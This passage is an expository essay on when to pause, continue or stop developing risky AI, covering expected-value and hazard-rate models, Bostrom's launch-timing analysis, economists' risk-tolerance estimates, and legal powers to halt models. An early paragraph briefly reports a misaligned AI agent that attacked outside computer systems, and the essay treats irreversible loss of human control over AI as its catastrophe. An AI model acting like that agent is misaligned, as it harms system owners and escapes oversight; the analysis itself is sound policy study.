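# When expected benefits argue against halting a system believed to be risky

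## The choice between continuing, pausing and stopping

The people who control a powerful system sometimes believe both that it may cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to halt it, and that it could bring immense benefits, which is a reason to keep it running. Doctors in charge of a drug trial and engineers preparing a rocket launch can face a version of this conflict. The developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it on a much larger scale.

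Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also wrote that a swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage if it were as misaligned as one that had recently attacked outside computer systems, but more capable. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

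### Three options

Someone in this position can continue, can pause, or can stop for good. A pause is a temporary stop to training, deployment or use, after which the decision-maker decides again. (A halt is any stop, temporary or permanent.)

A permanent stop gives up the system's benefits and removes its risk, whereas a pause only delays both unless something changes in the meantime. The case for a pause therefore depends on the likelihood of better safeguards, better evidence, or an agreement with a rival. Someone who thinks the risk is worth taking today can still favour a pause if the same launch would be much safer next year.

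In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) first compares launching a superintelligent AI now with never launching it, and then considers when to launch it as a separate problem. Launching early means accepting more risk from the AI, while launching late means that more people die of ordinary causes as they wait. If safety work makes hardly any progress, waiting reduces the risk very little, so the best choice is to launch soon or, if the danger is extremely high, never to launch. Pausing is not the best choice in either case, so it is not simply a moderate option between continuing and stopping.

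The difference between a pause and a permanent stop is whether somebody will decide again, and on what evidence, not how long the halt lasts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume, slowly, only if the talks fail. His plan includes that second decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually. Without a date or a condition for deciding again, a pause can become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

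### Expected value and irreversible loss

The usual way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a system is worth 100 units if it works, and launching it today carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −500. Launching has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, which is 40. Never launching is worth 0, so launching has the higher expected value.

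A one-year pause would forgo some of the benefits, making success worth 90 instead of 100, but safety work might cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent. The table compares the options for catastrophes with losses of 500 and 2,000.

| Choice | Catastrophe costs 500 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch today, 10 percent risk | 40 | −110 |
| Launch after a year, risk down to 4 percent | 66.4 | 6.4 |
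| Launch after a year, risk still 10 percent | 31 | −119 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

With the larger catastrophe, launching today is worse than never launching, but launching after a successful pause is better than either. With the smaller one, a pause that achieves nothing loses 9 units, and the launch is still worth making afterwards. The figures are invented, and in real cases people disagree about every one of them. The arithmetic shows only that pausing can rank above both other options or below one of them, depending on how the risk changes during the pause.

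This sum includes a catastrophe as a loss of 500, a number like any other, but some losses leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the catastrophe in his model as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Whoever orders a mistaken pause can end it, but what people lose in the meantime may not come back. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent many of them. He concludes that no option is a risk-free baseline. Continuing and pausing can therefore both lead to irreversible losses, but only a permanent loss of control would also prevent people from choosing again.

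### How danger adds up over time

A single probability, such as the 10 percent above, suits a danger that comes all at once. Many dangers continue as long as a situation lasts, and for these it is more useful to estimate the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The chance of getting through all twelve months is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. Gan uses the continuous form, in which monthly hazards of 0.01 add up to a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), also about 11 percent. At the same monthly hazard, the probability reaches about 21 percent after two years, 45 percent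 after five and 70 percent after ten. A monthly figure that sounds tolerable can therefore become hard to accept if nobody says how long the hazard will last.

A hazard can change over time. Gan's numerical scenario follows AI from the full automation of software engineering to systems that beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes eighteen months at full speed. The hazard starts at about half a percent a month. By the end, a single month at the prevailing rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. The numbers are a worked example based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, and are not measurements.

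The source of a risk matters as much as its size. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while step risk is incurred once, by taking a step such as launching a stronger system. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because if nobody can deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Time alone does not add to a step risk, so there is no general presumption for or against delay. The entry attributes the distinction to Bostrom, whose recent paper gives an example of both. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying each day without treatment, and a much larger one on the day of the operation. Delaying the operation makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the daily risk keeps accumulating.

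For AI, state risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and step risk from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model the hazard in any month, leaving safety research aside, is

*hazard = h + k × speed*

where *h* is the monthly state hazard at the current level of capability, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *speed* is the number of units gained per month. Going at half speed halves the second term but doubles the number of months, so the total step hazard stays the same while the total state hazard doubles. Say that a developer's present models carry a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month and that the move to the next generation adds 5 percent in all. If the move takes six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.012 + 0.05, a risk of about 6 percent. If it takes two years, it is 0.048 + 0.05, or about 9 percent. Slowness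 by itself has made things worse.

Safety research can reverse this result. In Gan's model, it builds a stock of knowledge that scales down all later hazard, so a slow path may end up much safer than a fast one. The central unknown, in his account, is how much protection a month of research provides.

The effect of a pause therefore depends on which activity it interrupts. If a company stops training stronger models, no new step risk arises during the pause, but the models already in use still produce state risk. Withdrawing a model from use ends the state risk from that model but doesn't reduce the risk from a stronger one in training. The world's existing state risk, from diseases, wars and other dangerous technologies, continues during either kind of pause.

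### Four questions

Arguments about pausing often run four questions together:

- Do the benefits justify the risk?
- Would waiting improve the decision?
- Will the people who promise to wait keep the promise?
- Does it help if one actor waits while others continue?

These questions are easily mixed, as in Amodei's case against stopping or pausing. He gives three reasons in one sentence: that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. The first reason belongs to the fourth question, and the other two belong to the first question. His assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise raises the third question, because it is a promise about future conduct. The sentence does not address the second question, but Amodei argues elsewhere that extra time has become useful now that there are capable models to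 study.

The answers can differ. In the table above, when the loss from a catastrophe is set at 500, the benefits justify the risk today, but waiting a year is better if the safety work succeeds. The answer to the second question therefore depends on whether that work would succeed, and Lifland and Amodei partly disagree about this. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei has written that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce it.

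A decision-maker may conclude that waiting is right and still not wait when the time comes, because by then the benefits are closer and the loss from giving them up is easier to see. This problem would exist even if there were only one AI developer.

Competition also raises the question of how much one company's pause would reduce the total risk, which doesn't depend on whether the benefits are worth that risk. If three companies each add a hazard of 1 percent a month, together they create a risk of about 30 percent over a year. If one of them pauses for the year and the other two carry on as before, the risk falls to about 21 percent. It falls further if the others also pause, and by less, or not at all, if they speed up to take the pausing company's customers.

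Gan's detailed model deals mainly with the second question. It assumes that the AI company obeys whatever rule the regulator sets, replaces the rival with a fixed limit on delay, and reports customer benefits and the risk of catastrophe separately, without converting one into the other. Its results help considerably in judging when waiting can improve safety, but they cannot establish whether anyone will wait.

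### Who can pause an AI system

The developer can pause or stop a system because it runs the training, chooses the release date and can cut off access to any model that customers reach through its computers. Anthropic used this power in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

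The European Commission also has a legal power of this kind. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most extreme measure open to the AI Office, which enforces these rules. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says that technical talks with developers remain its first choice.

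The United States government has already forced models offline. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It also says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and that the likely cause was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that gave users only what they could get from other public models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

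About three weeks later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, so they amounted to a pause rather than a permanent stop. According to DW, Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it look for security risks and address them. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

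The legal basis for this American power is in dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration controls the release of new models without explicit authority from Congress. It notes that an executive order signed ten days before the directive had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and that two weeks after the directive OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill granting such a power was under negotiation in September.

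The American restrictions applied to access and release, and the European power is to restrict, withdraw or recall models on the market. Much of the step risk arises from training a stronger model, and that decision still rests largely with the developer. Amodei has proposed that the government should also be able to block training inside companies if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports the idea. He expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

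## How large benefits can outweigh a high risk

The strongest expected-value case against a halt starts from the fact that everyone now alive will die even if nobody builds superintelligence, most of them within a few decades. Bostrom makes this point in a February 2026 working paper, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the technology could end ageing, people alive today might gain from a launch even at a very high risk that it kills them.

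Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, and much of what follows depends on that choice. He leaves the impersonal view, which counts all people who might ever live, for later work.

### Launching now or never

In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years.

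Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, against 40 years for never launching. Launching raises life expectancy if

*x < 1 − 40/1,400*, or about 97 percent.

At a risk of 97 percent, a person has a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 more years. That gives them an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they would have had anyway.

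The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length:

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly hazards of death before the launch and after a successful one, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the values of a year of life before and after. When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so *m₁/m₀* in the first example is 40/1,400. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

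| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. Even then, a one-in-three risk of universal death leaves average life expectancy no lower than before. The risk in these formulas is the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, in which case the tolerable risk of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction.

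### When to launch

Choosing a launch date means weighing the gain from further safety work against the deaths during the wait. The simplest way is to pick the date that gives an average person the best chance of living to see a successful launch.

Suppose that people die at a constant hazard *m*, so that a share exp(−*mt*) of them are still alive after *t* years. Suppose also that the risk of a fatal launch starts at *r₀* and shrinks at a constant proportional rate *s*, so that *r(t) = r₀ × exp(−st)*. The quantity to maximise is

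*exp(−mt) × (1 − r(t))*

Setting its derivative to zero gives *m × (1 − r) = s × r*. The left side is what another year of waiting costs: the chance of dying during that year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. The right side is how far the launch risk falls in a year. Waiting pays as long as the right side is larger, and it stops paying when the risk has fallen to

*r = m / (m + s)*

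If the risk is already below that level, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best wait is *ln(r₀ × (m + s)/m) / s* years. With 40 years of remaining life, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. The table applies the rule to a system that starts with a 50 percent risk.

| Rate of safety progress, *s* | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% (already met) | none | 50% |
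| 0.05 | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress shorten the wait. At *s* = 0.01, a year of safety work lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while deaths during that year amount to a loss of 1.25 points, so waiting is never worthwhile. At *s* = 0.5, safety work brings the risk below 5 percent in less than five years, and after that little risk is left to remove. The longest wait for this system, a little over nine years, occurs at a rate between these two.

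The rule sets the level of risk at which to launch, not a launch date. Someone who applies it again a year later, after a year's progress has lowered the risk, will get the same launch date. In this model, then, repeatedly postponing the launch would depart from the plan.

Bostrom cites Binder (2021) for the timing condition. In Binder's equivalent version, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard. At a 20 percent risk and *s* = 0.1, the chance of success is 80 percent and rises by 2 percentage points a year, a proportional rate of 2.5 percent. Binder's hazard, however, is the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity, which is much smaller than an individual's chance of dying. If that hazard were 0.1 percent a year, the rule at *s* = 0.1 would allow a launch only at a risk of about 1 percent, instead of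 20 percent.

The simple rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch. With no safety progress at all, it would have them launch even at a risk of 99 percent, since nothing else counts. Bostrom includes those years, which changes the launch level to *(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)*. With no safety progress this is 97 percent again, the result of the now-or-never model. For a system that starts at 50 percent risk, he finds a wait of 9.4 years if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and 3.9 years if it removes 50 percent. (Those rates correspond to an *s* of about 0.11 and 0.69.)

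Both versions assume that the hazard and the rate of progress stay constant, that the decision-maker knows the risk, and that a successful launch benefits everyone immediately.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 discounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the prize from 35 times the stake to less than twice the stake.

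The table shows the effect of this change and two others, with each row adding one change to those above it. The waits are Bostrom's figures for a system that starts at 50 percent risk. The second column follows from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | Wait at 10% a year | Wait at 50% a year |
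|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

A moderate discount rate cuts the 97 percent figure by more than half, and a rate of 5 percent a year cuts it to about 32 percent. The figure is therefore much less robust than the general argument. Anyone who discounts the future at these rates would refuse a 50 percent risk unless they also expected life after the launch to be better. The waiting times change less when safety work is quick, because under any of these assumptions the decision-maker then waits until the risk is fairly low.

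Better lives after the launch strengthen the case for launching early, but only up to a point. Bostrom shows that as the benefits grow without limit, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best approaches *(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + s)*, where *ρ* is the discount rate. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety work that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, that limit is about 34 percent. A developer facing a 50 percent risk should then wait more than three and a half years, even if the benefits were infinite. A failed launch forfeits the benefits, so beyond a certain size, increasing them adds little to the case for launching sooner.

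A higher discount rate can shorten the wait before launch. It always lengthens the wait when life is equally good before and after the launch, but when life afterwards is much better, impatient people want to reach it sooner. If life after launch is twice as good and safety work removes 10 percent of a 50 percent risk each year, the wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 5.7 years at 5 percent.

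The last row allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. Bostrom represents this with the utility function *u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)*, where *x* is discounted, quality-adjusted life and a higher *γ* means more caution. He takes *γ* = 0.26 from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then raises its utility by only about 67 percent, so a person with these preferences would turn down the coin toss.

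Even this cautious decision-maker accepts large risks. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of it each year, the decision-maker launches when the risk is still 20.6 percent. If safety work removes 50 percent a year, the decision-maker launches when the risk is 4.2 percent.

### A pause after the system exists

In these models, safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress will come in a burst once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for the system whose launch is in question. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Progress then slows as they solve the easier problems.

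One of his scenarios starts when the system is ready. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. With the 3 percent discount rate and the cautious utility function, the best pause is 3.6 months if the system starts at 5 percent risk, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

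Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed phases of progress ends. The particular lengths therefore reflect Bostrom's own assumptions, and the pattern of pausing for as long as safety work progresses quickly is more informative. The remaining risk can still be very high. A system that starts with a 50 percent risk still has a risk of about 26 percent after the 1.3-year pause.

The same assumption gives a reason to speed up the work before the pause. Suppose that AGI is five years away and that safety work until then removes only 5 percent of a 50 percent risk each year. If Bostrom's decision-maker can't change the pace, the best plan is to wait the five years and pause for 1.3 more, which brings the risk down to about 20 percent. If the decision-maker could have the system today, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 26 percent risk. This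 adds 6 points of risk, but about 12 percent of the people now alive would die during the five-year wait.

In this model, hurrying to AGI makes sense only if the developer then pauses before launching it. A developer who hurried and launched immediately would face the full 50 percent risk, while one who reached AGI five years later and also skipped the pause would face about 39 percent.

The best length for a pause also depends on ordinary mortality. For a system that is ready to launch and starts at a 50 percent risk, Bostrom finds that the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if people's yearly risk of death drops to the level he expects after a successful launch. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it grows to 14.9 years. If weaker AI makes the world more dangerous and doubles the death rate, the best pause stays at 1.3 years for this system but shrinks from 6.3 to 2.6 years for one that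 starts at an 80 percent risk.

Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. They thought this possibility deserved more than a side calculation and objected that he gave no estimate of how likely it was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that it had been slow so far.

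### Adding safety tests

In practice, a decision-maker will not know the starting risk. In Bostrom's last model, it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk at the first test is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

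The best plan is then to launch after enough good test results and wait after bad ones. In the scenario above, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster progress in the later years, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises by around 3 percent in both, because the decision-maker no longer has to choose one date for safe and dangerous systems alike. Bostrom stresses that the gain depends on whether the people in charge would let the results change their decision.

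### Whose waiting time

People's interests conflict over when to launch, and an average hides this. Under the simple rule with a 50 percent starting risk and *s* = 0.1, a person who expects to live ten more years does best with an immediate launch, while one who expects to live sixty does best to wait about twelve and a half years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. If policy gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many theories of justice require, the best date is earlier.

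He considers the opposite view, that a person of about seventy has already had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would give more weight to the young and lengthen the wait considerably. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loss, which successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health. Over two thirds would trade a month or less.

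### The conclusion and its warnings

Bostrom sums up his results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Part of Bostrom's reason is that a real pause may be much worse than the one in the models. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Developers may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempted on national-security grounds. Computing power and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause meant to be short may also become permanent. Bostrom lists these dangers without estimating their probabilities, so we can't tell from his list how often a badly designed pause would do more harm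 than no pause.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and indefinite extension. An international ban would need strict enforcement, and if it worked, research could not continue anywhere. Bostrom estimates that any developer's current lead is a few months. That might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause in his scenario, but not for the 1.3-year pause he finds best for a system with a 20 or 50 percent risk.

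### Replies to the paper

Most critics have accepted the algebra but disputed what it includes. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, objects above all to the restriction to existing people. He calls it a kind of deniability clause, because if anyone calls the results reckless, Bostrom can answer that they only show where one moral view leads, while policymakers may still take them as advice.

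In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible position and thinks it is useful to work out the parts separately. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Another commenter pointed out that some of the paper's sentences are not limited to the person-affecting view, including the one that calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. The criticism of that sentence is fair, although the paper states the restriction in its subtitle, abstract and conclusion.

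A related complaint is that the models measure well-being and leave out most of what people want. Haggstrom predicts that an average person, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey, but if he is right, the utility function from health economics poorly describes real preferences, since it allows launches at a risk of 20 percent and more.

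Kulveit mentioned wishes that counting life-years leaves out, such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss care for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had put off.

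Another objection on LessWrong starts from the paper's twenty-first footnote, where Bostrom says that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. The commenter compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The now-or-never model gives both deals the same value, an average of 42 years, and ranks both above doing nothing. The commenter argued that most people would find the second deal monstrous, but that the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

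Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent. It is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and it leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the numbers match, and that the killing produces extreme inequality between those who die and those who survive.

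The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With a 50 percent starting risk and safety work that removes 5 percent of it a year, the best time to launch in the model that counts all years equally is after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent and a life expectancy of 774 years. The commenter then asked what would change if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. By Bostrom's formula, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk of extinction would fall to about 16 percent. In this case, long delays therefore reduce existing people's life expectancy much less than the single best date suggests.

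Other commenters noted that every failure in these models means death and nothing worse. If a partly successful launch could leave many people in permanent servitude, the loss would be greater than that of their remaining years of life, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

The surgery analogy also raises the question of consent, because a patient can refuse an operation. Haggstrom would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Kulveit similarly argued that the paper leaves the timing of the operation to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask which way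 the people involved should try to push it.

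## What makes the calculation come out the other way

Most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation comes from extra years of life, and he counts only people alive today. Someone who accepts the same risk of extinction but expects AI to bring wealth more than longevity, or who also counts future generations, can conclude that the launch should wait or never happen. The answer also changes if the estimates are unreliable, or if the person making them would keep much of the gain and bear little of the loss.

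### How quickly extra wealth loses value

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who wants the highest expected welfare for everyone and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Running it makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10 percent a year, but each year also brings a probability *δ* that it kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). The planner should continue for as long as

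*g > δ × v(c)*

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, in multiples of a year's consumption *c*. The left side is the gain from another year of growth, and the right side is the expected loss of life. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because a typical value for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Population size cancels out because everyone in the model shares equally in the growth and the danger.

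Richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so *v* rises with consumption until the planner stops the AI. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Under this assumption, and at an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent.

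The coefficient *γ* measures this curvature. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and Bostrom set it at 0.26 for length of life. If *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling. With today's consumption set at 1, Jones's function becomes 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows. The planner now stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent.

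If the risk is 2 percent a year, the planner never starts, whichever function applies, because 0.02 × 6 is already more than 0.10. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and the logarithmic result is sensitive to them, falling from 40 years to none.

In his second model, the danger comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without it. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

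| Curvature *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a *γ* of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. When *γ* is 2, infinite wealth raises well-being from 6 to 7, but ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting. The net gain is half a point out of seven, so the planner accepts a risk of 7.1 percent.

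Longer lives make much more difference, because the ceiling on the value of consumption does not apply to extra years. In the columns for halved mortality, the yearly death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discounting, this makes each life worth a third more, and the planner would accept a 25 percent risk for that gain alone.

Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. The acceptable risk depends more on what AI would do for medicine than on how fast it would make the economy grow. A 10 percent risk is too high for someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer, unless utility is close to logarithmic, but someone who expects it to halve death rates might accept 25 percent.

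Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting for the risk to fall. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and notes that many people would instinctively want stricter limits.

### Paying for a lower risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower tolerances for risk. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth reaches 30 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2.

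Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a sensible planner would refuse almost any risk is fragile, because the 0.28 percent figure depends heavily on how much a year of life is worth. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their results correspond to a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, well-being is already within half a percent of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk would be about 16 percent.

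Their results on willingness to pay hold up better. These are estimates of the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make a risky AI certainly safe. With logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and using Jones's value of life would lower this only to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so people who gave up 87.5 percent would be back at today's level in about seven years.

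Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

How much of that to spend depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

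Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the rest it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could hardly reduce it. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations. Including one future generation as large as today's population raises the average to 18.4 percent.

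A pause also gives up economic output in exchange for safety. Jones draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. It did so by cutting back economic activity, much as a pause would.

### Counting future people

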